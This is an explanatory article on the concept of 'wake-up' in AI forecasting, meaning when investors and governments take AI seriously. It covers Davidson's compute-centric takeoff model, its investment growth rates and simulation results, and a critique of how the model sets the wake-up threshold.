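# Wake-up in AI forecasting: the point at which society takes AI progress seriously

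## What wake-up means and who is supposed to wake up

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), wake-up is the point at which investors, governments or the public recognise what advanced AI could do and change their behaviour as a result. Forecasters care about it because investment in chips and research may then rise sharply, and laws and treaties that were not politically feasible before may suddenly become so. The term covers both recognising AI's economic and military value, which gives people a reason to build it faster, and recognising its dangers, which may give them a reason to slow down.

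Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), established the term in forecasting. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how quickly AI might go from being very useful to being able to do almost all mental work. The answer depended partly on how fast people would spend money on AI, which in turn depended on when they realised how valuable it was.

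### Timelines, takeoff and effective compute

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and the level matters as much as the date. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, originally modeled when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, according to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Other forecasters give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Manual jobs also involve cognitive tasks. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of a plumber, whose cognitive tasks include taking in the sights and sounds of the problem and choosing a plan.

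Systems between present AI and AGI can do some share of these tasks. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, so 20% means tasks that account for a fifth of the pay for cognitive work. He counts a task as one that AI can "readily automate", even if people still do it, if organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year and there is enough computing power to run as many copies as it would take to replace those people.

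Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from large economic usefulness to AGI. Davidson measures it as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary, but 5% might reflect a single success such as automated driving, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. A fast takeoff is compatible with a long timeline, because AGI could be decades away and still arrive within a year or two of AI's first large effects on the economy.

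Davidson measures the distance to cover during takeoff in effective compute, the computation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If developers with 2025 algorithms get from one arithmetic operation what took ten operations with 2020 algorithms, the same machines supply ten times the effective compute. His best guess was that AGI needs about 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks. That is four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and he thought anything from one to eight plausible. For the largest training run at any given time,

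effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

Spending affects the last term directly, and it affects the other two by funding research on algorithms and chips. Wake-up is the moment when that spending starts to grow faster.

### Davidson's key actors

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson uses "wake up" to describe "key actors" recognizing the economic and strategic value of AI, where "strategic" covers military and security uses. A footnote lists the key actors as the governments of powerful nations, the leaders of large technology companies, and militaries. The definition does not mention the general public or the dangers of AI.

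Davidson expected a wake-up because investment in AI was far smaller than the gains he thought it could bring. World output was about $85 trillion a year, and he believed that AI well short of AGI could double it, perhaps several times over. Annual investment in AI hardware and software was between a hundred and ten thousand times smaller than those gains. He granted that governments, chip manufacturers and investors already knew AI was strategically important, but argued that their actions implied they still greatly underestimated it.

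On this view, people show they are awake by what they do with their money, so a minister's speech about an AI revolution does not count. But low spending may not mean low awareness. An investor may believe AI will be worth trillions and still hold back because the gains look decades away or competitors seem likely to capture them.

In his report, Davidson expected the key actors to wake up, at the very latest, when AI was producing tens of trillions of dollars a year. He thought they would probably wake up much earlier, once impressive demonstrations made AI's potential obvious. According to his summary, the funding could come from AI companies reinvesting what they earn from their products, or from outside investors attracted by demonstrations.

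A rough calculation led Davidson to think wake-up would very likely come before the start of takeoff as he defines it. Suppose AI takes over 20% of cognitive tasks and the people who did them move to the remaining 80%. Each remaining task then has 25% more workers (100/80 = 1.25), and if capital grows in step, output rises by about a quarter, or some $20 trillion. The summary gives about $10 trillion because it counts only the half of world output that goes to labour. Either sum would be hard to overlook. But AI that *could* automate a fifth of cognitive work adds nothing to output until people use it, so if adoption is slow, wake-up has to come from demonstrations. In his simulation, Davidson placed wake-up earlier still, at the point where AI can readily automate 6% of tasks.

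### Older uses and a wider meaning

Before Davidson's report, writers already used "wake up" to mean recognising the danger of AI. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022) describes people who trust that some alarming AI incident "will wake people up". So8res is the forum name of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Soares called this hope wishful thinking and cited COVID-19 as a warning to which, in his judgement, the American government had not responded competently. There is no known use of the word in the investment sense from before Davidson's report.

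The ideas behind both senses are older than the word. In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, Muehlhauser (2013), then at MIRI, described an argument for hope. Progress in fields such as computer vision, speech and games had mostly been smooth, so visible signals would probably precede human-level AI. Leaders who saw those signals would probably take safety measures, as they had against asteroids, and those measures would be enough. Muehlhauser doubted each step. He put the chance of no visible signals above 10%, noted that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their measures to be inadequate. In the discussion under *Elites and AI* (2013), his collection of other people's opinions on the question, a reader wrote of an "AI Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957.

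Levin and Maas anticipated the investment side of wake-up in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020). They supposed that research might one day reach a stage where the remaining problems on the way to AGI are understood well enough for a huge engineering effort to solve them. A state that noticed this could decide quite suddenly to spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or the Apollo moon programme. Each took about 0.4% of American output at its peak, or some $80 billion a year when they wrote.

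The researcher Carl Shulman links the two lines of thought. Muehlhauser credited him with the structure of the argument for hope, and Davidson thanked him for introducing many of the core ideas of the takeoff report.

After Davidson, the term came to cover more people and more things they might notice. By the end of 2023, a popular account of his model had used "wakeup time" for the date after which everyone realises that AI is a big deal. A 2025 revision of the model predicted "societal wake-up" in 2026, with a surge of investment and much stronger public concern and regulation arriving together. By then, a reader could no longer tell from the term alone whether people were recognising AI's value or its danger.

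Davidson had used "wake-up" to forecast what powerful people would do once the evidence reached them, but others began to use the verb for something one does to people on purpose, as a goal of campaigning. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the near future, was written partly to "wake up the world", according to an interview about it by Luisa Rodriguez.

### Value and danger

A grid can show who wakes up and what they wake up to. Davidson's technology leaders belong with the investors, since they direct their companies' money, and his militaries belong with governments. Several of the examples come from *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a list of changes that might happen in the world before AGI arrives.

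| Who wakes | To the value of AI | To the danger of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and technology companies | Davidson expects impressive demonstrations to draw in outside money. | Kokotajlo imagines investment falling if AGI comes to look as dangerous as nuclear rocketry. |
| Governments and militaries | Levin and Maas describe a state starting a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. | Muehlhauser sets out the case that leaders will take safety measures once they see clear signals. |
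| The public | Kokotajlo notes that people who recognise a transformative technology early can win windfalls, until others crowd in. | Kokotajlo lists panic among the possible effects of greater attention. |

Kokotajlo also explains most directly why the columns diverge. He describes a possible "rush for AGI", in which major nations begin megaprojects, and a possible "rush away from AGI", in which people come to see AGI the way they see human cloning. More investment might bring AGI sooner and leave a smaller share of the money for safety. It might also leave less idle computing hardware for a new AI to spread onto, which would make its arrival less abrupt. Less investment might have the opposite effects. A single accident or demonstration could raise attention without determining which rush follows.

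People disagree about whether waking up to the danger of AI would slow anyone down. *Elites and AI* reproduces a passage in which the economist James Miller asks the reader to imagine a racehorse with poor odds, where the world ends if the horse loses. A gambler who knows this bets everything on the horse, because a losing bet no longer matters. Miller thinks private investors could reason the same way about superhuman AI. He also thinks the United States and China could each race ahead despite knowing the risk, because neither would trust the other to go slowly. The economist Robin Hanson replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, but didn't explain why. Miller's example of racing states also shows that "danger" can mean two things. A government alarmed at what a rival might do with AI has good reason to speed up, whereas a government alarmed that nobody can control the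 technology has reason to restrain it at home and abroad.

In the same collection, Paul Christiano and Wei Dai both expected powerful people to recognize the danger of AI, but they disagreed about whether this would happen in time. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought it would become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that AI able to compete with humans across the board was coming, and that governments would grow more concerned as this became clear. Dai, a cryptographer, foresaw a "last-minute scramble" by elites to slow AI down, probably too late to matter.

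The two kinds of evidence may also arrive at different times. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson asks separately how long before the point of no return (after which people can no longer change how things turn out) there will be clear evidence of AI risk, and how long before it there will be clear evidence that AI will be transformative. He also warns that economic figures lag behind capabilities and may show a change only long after developers have built dangerous systems. People who wait for growth statistics before taking AI seriously could therefore miss the danger.

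### Warning shots, fire alarms and crunch time

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could lead people to act on a larger danger. It is a possible cause of wake-up, though writers often conflate the two. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its author's earlier assumption that one would follow the other: "some sort of warning shot and politicians will wake up". Soares objects that a warning shot can occur without politicians waking up. Wake-up can also occur without a warning shot, as when an impressive product demonstration wakes investors to AI's value without harming anybody.

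A fire alarm is a signal that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to act at once, whatever its value as evidence. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that AGI will have none. Individuals can wake up without one, but they do so privately and by different amounts. A reader commenting on that essay recalled that computers winning at the board game Go sooner than expected had "definitely made me far more worried", but still much less worried than many acquaintances.

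Crunch time is the period between wake-up and full automation. The 2025 revision of Davidson's model uses the phrase in roughly this way, though other writers tie it to the approach of powerful AI, whether or not anyone has woken up. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Shulman declined to support a voluntary pause by AI companies but saw a stronger case for binding international controls closer to "crunch time". The difference matters if key actors are slow, because if they wake up only when automation is complete, there is no crunch time under the first definition, while under the looser one it happens before wake-up.

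### A moment or a process

Models treat wake-up as a point because a simulation needs a rule for when to change its numbers. In Davidson's model, investment grows at one set of rates before wake-up and at a faster set after it. Real recognition is more likely to come gradually and to reach some people years before others. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) opens with the line "You can see the future first in San Francisco", which implies that most people elsewhere have yet to see it.

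Levin and Maas give the best reason to expect a more abrupt wake-up. They think governments in effect keep asking whether any amount of money would let them sprint to AGI from where they are now. While the answer is no, governments give up little by cooperating with other states. Once the answer becomes yes, their incentives change suddenly, even if the research behind the new answer built up over many years. The argument concerns a handful of states and AI's strategic value, and it gives no reason to expect the public to wake up as suddenly.

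A government can also wake up too early. Levin and Maas give the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993. DARPA was pursuing what people would now call AGI, with only a primitive understanding of what that would take. Kokotajlo suggests that if attention rises and AGI does not arrive soon afterwards, a period of disillusionment may follow, and the same actors would then have to wake up again.

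## Economic models: wake-up as the point where investment speeds up

In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's simulation of AI takeoff, wake-up happens on a single date. Before that date, spending on AI research grows at about the rates of the early 2020s. Afterwards, it grows as fast as Davidson thinks laboratories and chip factories could absorb the money. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Its paper *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website, also built by Epoch AI, where anyone can change the assumptions and see how the forecast changes.

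### How the model works

At each short time step, the model recalculates the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, a run equivalent to 10³² arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can do 20% of tasks, and a run of 10³⁶ produces AGI. The largest public training run as of July 2022 had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one thirty-millionth of the amount needed for 20%.

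Automation then raises output. If AI takes over half of all tasks, each remaining task has twice as many workers, and output doubles as long as AI keeps pace on its own tasks. AI may also do far more of its tasks than people ever did, which raises output further. But the gain has a limit, because the economy still needs the human tasks and extra work on one task only partly makes up for missing work on another. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by something between

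1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³.

For half of all tasks the range is two to eight times. For a fifth of them it is 1.25 to just under two.

The same arithmetic applies to research on chips and algorithms, where "output" means the amount of research done in a year. Davidson converts research into progress using a type of growth model in which each improvement takes more work than the last. Every time the total research done so far doubles, the quantity being improved doubles *r* times. He estimates *r* at about 5 for the computation a dollar buys and 1.25 for the efficiency of algorithms. Better chips and algorithms increase effective compute at the next step, so AI takes over more tasks and research speeds up again. Economic growth also allows larger training runs, because the model sets training budgets as a share of world output.

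The need for physical equipment slows this loop. The model reserves a fixed share of tasks for machines and buildings, and neither people nor AI can do them. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs without any additional equipment would raise world output only about sixfold but speed up chip research about a hundredfold. In research on algorithms, computing power for experiments plays the role of equipment.

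According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, automation's effect on chips and algorithms becomes significant compared with that of growing human investment only when AI has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks. Its effect on training budgets becomes significant at about 45%. Neither percentage accounts for bottlenecks, which would raise both somewhat. Below these levels, AI progress in the model speeds up mainly because people decide to spend more, so the model needs a separate rule for when they do.

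### The switch at 6% of tasks

In Davidson's model, wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. He calls 6% his "current best-guess value" and doesn't derive it in his summary. He values automating 1% of cognitive work at about $500 billion a year, so 6% would be worth about $3 trillion a year. He put AI at the time below 1%, because estimates of the size of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion.

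AI may have earned very little of that $3 trillion by then, so setting the switch at 6% assumes that demonstrations and early products will persuade investors before most of the revenue arrives. A higher threshold would be more realistic if investors wait for revenue, and a lower one might be if a striking demonstration is enough to persuade them.

The switch also changes all the key actors' spending on the same date. The model does not work out whether a company would profit from a bigger training run. Davidson lists this among the limitations and describes the change in investment as resting on "hacky assumptions".

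In the model, the switch to wake-up depends only on AI's value, and wake-up always speeds up investment. The model does not include a government that recognizes the danger of AI and restricts training runs. When Davidson adjusted the model's results to reach his own final estimates, he allowed for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down because of catastrophic risks.

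### What changes at wake-up

The table gives yearly growth rates on either side of the switch. Those for research spending before wake-up are close to recent trends.

| Quantity | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chip research | 4–5% | 17% |
| Spending on research into algorithms | 20% | 25% |
| Number of chips in the world | 6–18% (recent growth in chip-industry revenue) | 22% |
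| Share of the world's chips used for the largest training run | constant from 2030 | 75%, up to a cap |

These are instantaneous rates, which assume continuous compounding. A quantity growing at 22% is 25% larger after a year (e^0.22 ≈ 1.25), and one growing at 97% is 2.6 times as large. Instantaneous rates are useful because they add when quantities are multiplied together.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls his numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He gives them to two significant figures but thinks one would be much more appropriate. To estimate them, he looked for cases in which an industry or research field had grown under very strong demand.

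He assumed that after wake-up buyers would pay for as many chips as the industry could make, so the limit would be how fast production could expand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for many other firms, is a better guide to that limit than the whole industry, whose revenue grew by 6% a year from 2012 to 2020 because demand was holding it back. TSMC's revenue grew by 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and by 29% from 2019 to 2021. But a single company can take customers and experts from its rivals, and TSMC's workforce grew by only 8% a year, so it is doubtful that the company could keep up such growth for long.

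During the Second World War, governments bought all the munitions that factories could produce. In the countries Davidson examined, output mostly grew by 20% to 45% a year, and in the United States by as much as 80% from a low starting point. Much of this growth came from converting existing factories, which is not possible for advanced chips. Building a new chip factory takes two to five years. If the number of factories doubled in the time it takes to build one, output would grow by 14% to 35% a year, though Davidson thought even this assumption aggressive.

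He estimated ranges of 15–30% from the evidence on TSMC, 20–30% from munitions and 10–25% from factories, then averaged their midpoints to get about 22%. He would be surprised by a true figure below 10% or above 40%. At 40%, chip production would double every 21 months, even though the process is complex and needs specialised workers.

The 17% for chip research comes from a similar search. American defence research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research, which started from a small base, grew by 36% a year from 1954 to 1966. Among companies with fast-growing revenue, the chip designer Nvidia increased its research spending by 19% a year from 2016 to 2021, while TSMC increased its by 4–5%. Davidson also considered research on COVID-19, where the number of papers grew almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020. This made him more confident that scientists can change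 fields quickly, though he doubted that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as existing experts.

When spending on chip research speeds up, chips take years to start improving much faster, because progress depends on all the research done so far and one year's budget adds little to that total. Suppose the total has been growing by 5% a year when annual spending switches to 17% growth. Five years later the total is growing by only about 8% a year, and its growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%. Between 2006 and 2022, the computation per dollar of graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, grew by 28% a year while total chip research grew by 5.4%, a ratio of 5.2. At that ratio, the computation a dollar buys would at first keep growing by about 25% a year, doubling roughly every three years. Eventually it would grow by 5.2 × 17% = 88% a year, doubling about every nine months.

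Davidson worried that this delay was too long. People who have just realised what AI is worth might double research budgets immediately, but in the model they can only raise the growth rate. But he also says in his summary that the field may not be able to use so much new money productively.

Wake-up makes the least difference to algorithms, because spending on algorithm research was already growing quickly. Based on the number of authors publishing papers, it grew by an estimated 20% a year in computer vision and 36% in language processing between 2012 and 2020. Davidson compared the computer vision figure with progress on an established image-recognition test, where the computation needed for a given score had halved every 16 months, and got an *r* of about 2.5. He halved this, partly because researchers get quick feedback from such a test but wouldn't have that feedback when training the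 first AGI. With *r* at 1.25, the efficiency of algorithms grows by 25% a year before wake-up and 31% after it. Using 2.5 instead would bring AGI forward by about three years.

### The share of chips in one training run

The largest immediate change is in how the world uses its existing chips. Davidson thought that a single training run could realistically use at most about a tenth of the computation that all the world's chips perform in a year, for example by using 30% of them for four months. In 2022 the largest run was between a thousand and ten thousand times smaller than this limit. Companies could therefore make a run much bigger by concentrating more of the existing chips on it, without waiting for new factories.

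He expected them to use up much of this room before wake-up. He roughly projected that the cost of the largest run would rise from about $10 million in 2022 to about $4 billion in 2030, doubling every eleven months, while the world's stock of suitable chips would grow only fivefold. That would leave room for a further increase of ten to a hundred times. From 2030 until wake-up, the model holds the share constant, so training runs grow only as fast as the number of chips.

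So in this framework, training budgets can grow 400-fold before the key actors wake up. A steep rise in spending during the 2020s is not enough to show that wake-up in Davidson's sense has happened, since he assumed that spending would rise steeply before it.

The published versions give different rates for the share's growth afterwards. From 2012 to 2018 it grew by about 150% a year, or a factor of ten every 18 months, and Davidson expected engineering difficulties to slow this down. In the detailed discussion in Part 1 of the *Takeoff speeds report*, he guesses a factor of ten every two years, an instantaneous rate of about 110%. The overview and the closing estimates in the same part give 75%. The online summary gives both "~3X per year" and 72% in one sentence, but tripling every year is a rate of 110%, and 72% is only slightly more than a doubling. The summary apparently combines an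 older estimate with a newer one.

The disagreement over the growth rate hardly matters for a takeoff of four orders of magnitude. If the share has room to grow tenfold, it reaches the cap after about three years at 75% and about two years at 110%, and the faster rate shortens the whole takeoff by a couple of months. The rate matters more if the share has a lot of room to grow and the distance to AGI is small.

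### From growth rates to years

In the first years after wake-up, spending on the largest training run grows by 97% a year (22% + 75%). Adding 25% for growth in the computation a dollar buys and 31% for better algorithms gives 153%. Dividing by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, gives about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

When the largest run reaches its cap of a tenth of the world's computation, the 75% drops out of the sum. Davidson puts growth from then on at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. That total requires computation per dollar to be growing by about 39% a year by then, which is roughly the rate that the delayed effect of research spending would produce four years after wake-up.

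His best guess for the effective compute gap is four orders of magnitude, and the growing share of chips covers one of them. The other three take about eight years at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which is his estimate for takeoff driven by human investment alone. He suggests thinking of this as a world where developers use their AIs only for demonstrations.

Davidson also ran the calculation with the growth rates in Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. She then projected when developers could afford it. In her projection, training budgets double every two and a half years until they reach 1% of American output, then grow by 3% a year, with no wake-up that speeds up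 investment.

| | Bio Anchors at first | Bio Anchors later | Davidson just after wake-up | Davidson later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent on the largest run | 28% | 3% | 97% | 22% |
| Computation per dollar | 28% | 28% | 25% | about 39% |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 28% | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Total | 84% | 59% | 153% | about 92% |
| Orders of magnitude a year | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

At Cotra's rates, four orders of magnitude take 11 years at the faster pace and 15 at the slower one. The comparison isolates the effect of wake-up fairly well. Chips and algorithms together contribute 56% a year both in Cotra's early projection and in Davidson's for the years just after wake-up, so the initial difference comes entirely from spending on training. Later, Davidson's faster chip progress also contributes.

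By a similar calculation, if wake-up never happens, research rates stay the same, the share of chips is constant and the number of chips grows by 6% to 18% a year, then effective compute grows by 0.24 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, four orders of magnitude take roughly 14 to 16 years. On Davidson's assumptions, wake-up therefore cuts the human-investment takeoff to a little over half that length.

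The effect is more dramatic if the gap is small. Davidson calculates that growth in human investment could cross a gap of two orders of magnitude in two or three years. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes an extreme case in which one large buyer secures most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and trains a model with a hundred times more computation than any earlier model. That single purchase could take AI from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing nearly all of it.

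Davidson notes that companies could prevent this by scaling up while AI is still weak, leaving no room for a sudden purchase later. He does not conclude that they should, because larger training runs might themselves cause wake-up and bring AGI forward by many years, leaving less time for safety research and other preparation.

### How the estimate falls to three years

The eight-year figure comes from simple addition. The full simulation models human investment in more detail, and this first lengthens takeoff to about 12 years. For instance, new chip designs take time to reach production, and each year's chips only add to the existing stock. The simulation also includes a penalty for crowding, because ten researchers working at once make less than ten times the progress of one.

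In these simulations, automation then shortens the crossing from 12 years to about five. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the general economy, it may already do 40% of those in AI research, because Davidson assumes that research is somewhat easier to automate. After wake-up, the simulated developers also use a quickly rising share of the world's computing power to run AIs that do research.

The five years come from one scenario that uses a best guess for every parameter. To allow for uncertainty, Davidson and Epoch AI ran the simulation 10,000 times with parameters drawn at random from plausible ranges, a method called Monte Carlo analysis. They redrew any set of parameters that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research.

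Discarding those draws removed many of the wide gaps. If AGI needs relatively little effective compute, a wide gap would mean that developers had already passed the 20% level, which was plainly false. The median gap fell from four orders of magnitude to 3.3, and the median takeoff fell to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work shortened the takeoff by another year.

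The final median takeoff is 2.9 years, counting only the simulations that reach full automation by 2100. In a tenth of those, takeoff took less than 0.8 years, and in another tenth it took more than 12.5. With a lower estimate of what AGI requires, around 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶, the median falls to 1.7 years. The medians also differ between versions of the model. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical account on Epoch AI's website, gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and AGI in 2045, compared with 2043 in Davidson's summary.

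After considering what the model leaves out, Davidson kept his own median at three years but widened the range. He gave a 10% chance to a takeoff of 0.3 years or less, because a sudden advance in algorithms might carry AI across even a large gap within months. He gave another 10% to a takeoff of more than 20 years, because delays in gathering data, putting AI to use and moving people to new jobs could make it much slower.

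### When wake-up comes and how much depends on it

The *Monte Carlo analysis* reports a median wake-up date of 2036. Wake-up occurs by 2026 in a tenth of the simulations, and not until 2083 or later in another tenth. A popular account of the model gave an earlier date, around 2034.

The median date on which AI can readily automate 20% of tasks is in 2038, less than two years after the median wake-up, and the median date for full automation is in 2043. The gap of almost seven years between the median dates for wake-up and full automation may not be the typical time between them in a simulation. For example, the median dates for 20% and full automation are five years apart, but the median takeoff, which is the time between those two points in each simulation, is 2.9 years. These two figures also come from different sets of simulations, because those that do not reach full automation by 2100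 count towards the median dates but not towards the median takeoff.

At every percentile from the 10th to the 90th, the simulated date of wake-up is within a year of the date when AI can readily automate 20% of the tasks in AI research. At the median, the two dates are about a month apart. Although Davidson defined wake-up in terms of the whole economy, it roughly coincides with a level of automation that companies could observe in their own laboratories before outsiders saw much change in the economy.

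In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft proposed treating wake-up as the start of takeoff by default, so that readers would have one less concept to follow. The reviewer also asked how well the model would have predicted the decade after 2012 if started in that year. Davidson kept the 20% starting point. Under the reviewer's proposal, the length of takeoff would have depended directly on when people recognise AI's value, so forecasting technical progress would have partly required forecasting investor psychology.

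The wake-up threshold, set at 6%, has fairly little effect on the length of takeoff. Davidson tested each parameter by moving it from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. The two most important were the effective compute that AGI requires and the size of the gap, followed by the crowding penalty in research and the returns to research on algorithms. Neither the wake-up threshold nor the growth rates of investment are among the seven he lists as most important. This is expected if wake-up nearly always comes before the 20% mark, since moving the threshold from 6% to, say, 4% or 8% changes what happens before takeoff begins. A threshold above 20% would have a larger effect, because investment would still be growing at the slower rates when takeoff began.

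The spending surge also brings AGI modestly closer. Davidson estimates that faster growth in the share of world output spent on training makes AGI about two years earlier than in Bio Anchors, and that AI's help to research and the economy before AGI makes it about six years earlier. Other features of the model delay it. In the best-guess scenario, full automation arrives in 2044, compared with 2050 for Cotra's less demanding milestone of transformative AI.

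However, wake-up and automation are not fully separate causes, because more spending leads sooner to AI that can help with research. The size of the gap affects both. If AGI's requirements stay fixed, a wider gap means AI reaches both the 6% and 20% levels with less effective compute. Investors in the model then wake up earlier and AGI arrives sooner, even though takeoff lasts longer.

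## Criticisms and revisions of the economic models

In Davidson's model, assuming that AGI is harder to build can make investors wake up earlier. A critic who read the model's code noticed this odd result while asking how much to trust its forecasts. The result comes from the curve that links effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do. Investment starts growing faster when that share reaches 6%, so the curve's shape partly determines the date of wake-up.

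### How a harder AGI brings wake-up forward

A forecaster might decide that the hardest cognitive tasks need a different kind of training that takes more computation. GPT-1, an early language model, and AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II partly by trial and error, were about the same size, but AlphaStar took about 20,000 times as much computation to train. If AI needs training like AlphaStar's only for the last stretch to AGI, the forecaster should raise the requirement for AGI and leave the requirement for the 20% milestone unchanged.

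In Davidson's best guess, AGI takes 10³⁶ operations and the effective compute gap is 10⁴, which puts the 20% milestone at 10³². Raising the AGI requirement to 10³⁹ and the gap to 10⁷ leaves that milestone unchanged, but the model then puts wake-up about two and a half years sooner. Wake-up should not move, because the new values add no information about the easier tasks.

The code spaces out the milestones with a unit equal to the seventh root of the gap. The 20% milestone is the AGI requirement divided by this unit to the power of 7, and the 5% milestone is the AGI requirement divided by the unit to the power of 9.5. The 5% milestone is therefore always 2.5 units, on a logarithmic scale, below the 20% milestone:

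compute for 5% = compute for 20% ÷ gap^(2.5/7).

AI that can do 5% of tasks needs 27 times less effective compute than AI that can do 20% if the gap is 10⁴, and 316 times less if the gap is 10⁷. The table's entries are exponents of ten, so 32 means 10³² operations.

| Share of tasks | Best guess | Harder AGI, Davidson's curve | Harder AGI, critic's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |
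| 6% (wake-up) | 30.7 | 29.7 | 30.7 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 20% | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35 | 36.7 |
| 100% | 36 | 39 | 39 |

The effective compute needed for wake-up falls about tenfold. This effect can outweigh a change in the other direction. Kokotajlo's estimates for the model were 3 × 10²⁹ operations for AGI and a gap of 100. Raising them to 10³³ and 10⁵ more than triples the compute needed to reach the 20% milestone, but wake-up still comes sooner because the compute needed for the 6% level falls nearly threefold.

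The critic proposed a curve that fixes the requirement for a tenth of tasks at 14% of the 20% requirement, and the requirement for a twentieth at 3.7% of it. These fractions reproduce Davidson's best guess, so the two curves differ only when someone changes the gap. With the harder AGI, wake-up no longer moves, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. At least part of the extra time probably comes from the middle of the critic's curve. The 50% milestone needs about 50 times more effective compute than on Davidson's curve, so AI takes longer to become a major help in research.

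The curves also give different predictions for the case where AGI turns out to be easy once AI can do 20% of tasks, for instance because of a new way of getting models to reason. The gap between that point and AGI then shrinks to almost nothing. On Davidson's curve, all the milestones bunch together near 10³², so wake-up comes three years later than in his best guess, while AGI comes a little over a year sooner. On the critic's curve, the date of wake-up doesn't change and AGI comes 3.4 years sooner.

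Davidson, who commented on a draft of the critique, linked the two halves of the curve because finding tasks bunched together above 20% would be some evidence that they are also bunched together below it. This seems right for evidence about how much tasks vary in difficulty generally, but it doesn't apply to evidence about the hardest tasks alone. Davidson's curve links the two halves completely. The critic accepted that removing the link was a drawback of the new curve, and offered it mainly to make the hidden assumption visible.

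Davidson also chose the shape of his curve partly for convenience. In his report, he expected the distance from 1% to 20% of tasks to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. That would be four orders of magnitude or more, but his best-guess curve puts only two orders of magnitude between the very first tasks and 20%. When the critic adjusted the alternative curve to match Davidson's stated view, AGI came a little over two years sooner. Wake-up would presumably also come earlier relative to the start of takeoff.

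The critic's wider objection was that users change one parameter at a time, although what the parameters represent may change together in reality. This affects several of Davidson's conclusions, including his claim that a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI. In one of the critic's examples, AI quickly automates some easy tasks, but a shortage of good data delays the rest. Disappointed investors then cut their spending, and AGI arrives later even though it never needed an enormous amount of computation. Davidson's model cannot produce this scenario because its key actors, once they wake up, never stop taking AI progress seriously.

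### Davidson on profit motives

A reader of the report asked Davidson how falling prices and unemployment would affect companies' incentives to automate. Davidson replied that he had assumed the rise in investment after wake-up instead of deriving it from what companies stood to gain, and called this "a significant weakness of the report".

He then described how the assumption could fail. AI companies might find it hard to keep much of the value they create, and so be unable to raise money for training runs that cost much more than, say, $5 billion, even after many actors had woken up. Takeoff would then be slower than in his model.

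His example of therapy shows one way this could happen. If AI made a hundred times as much therapy available, the price would fall, and the industry's revenue would grow by much less than a hundredfold. Patients would get most of the benefit, so an investor who foresaw all this might still decline to fund the next model. Low spending would then reflect competition and prices, and demonstrations of what AI can do would not raise it.

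### GATE: a model in which everyone is already awake

Davidson mentioned in the same exchange that Epoch AI was working on a model that would derive investment from its returns. Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) in March 2025. One motivation for replacing fixed investment rules like Davidson's was that they could produce unreasonable decisions when users chose extreme settings.

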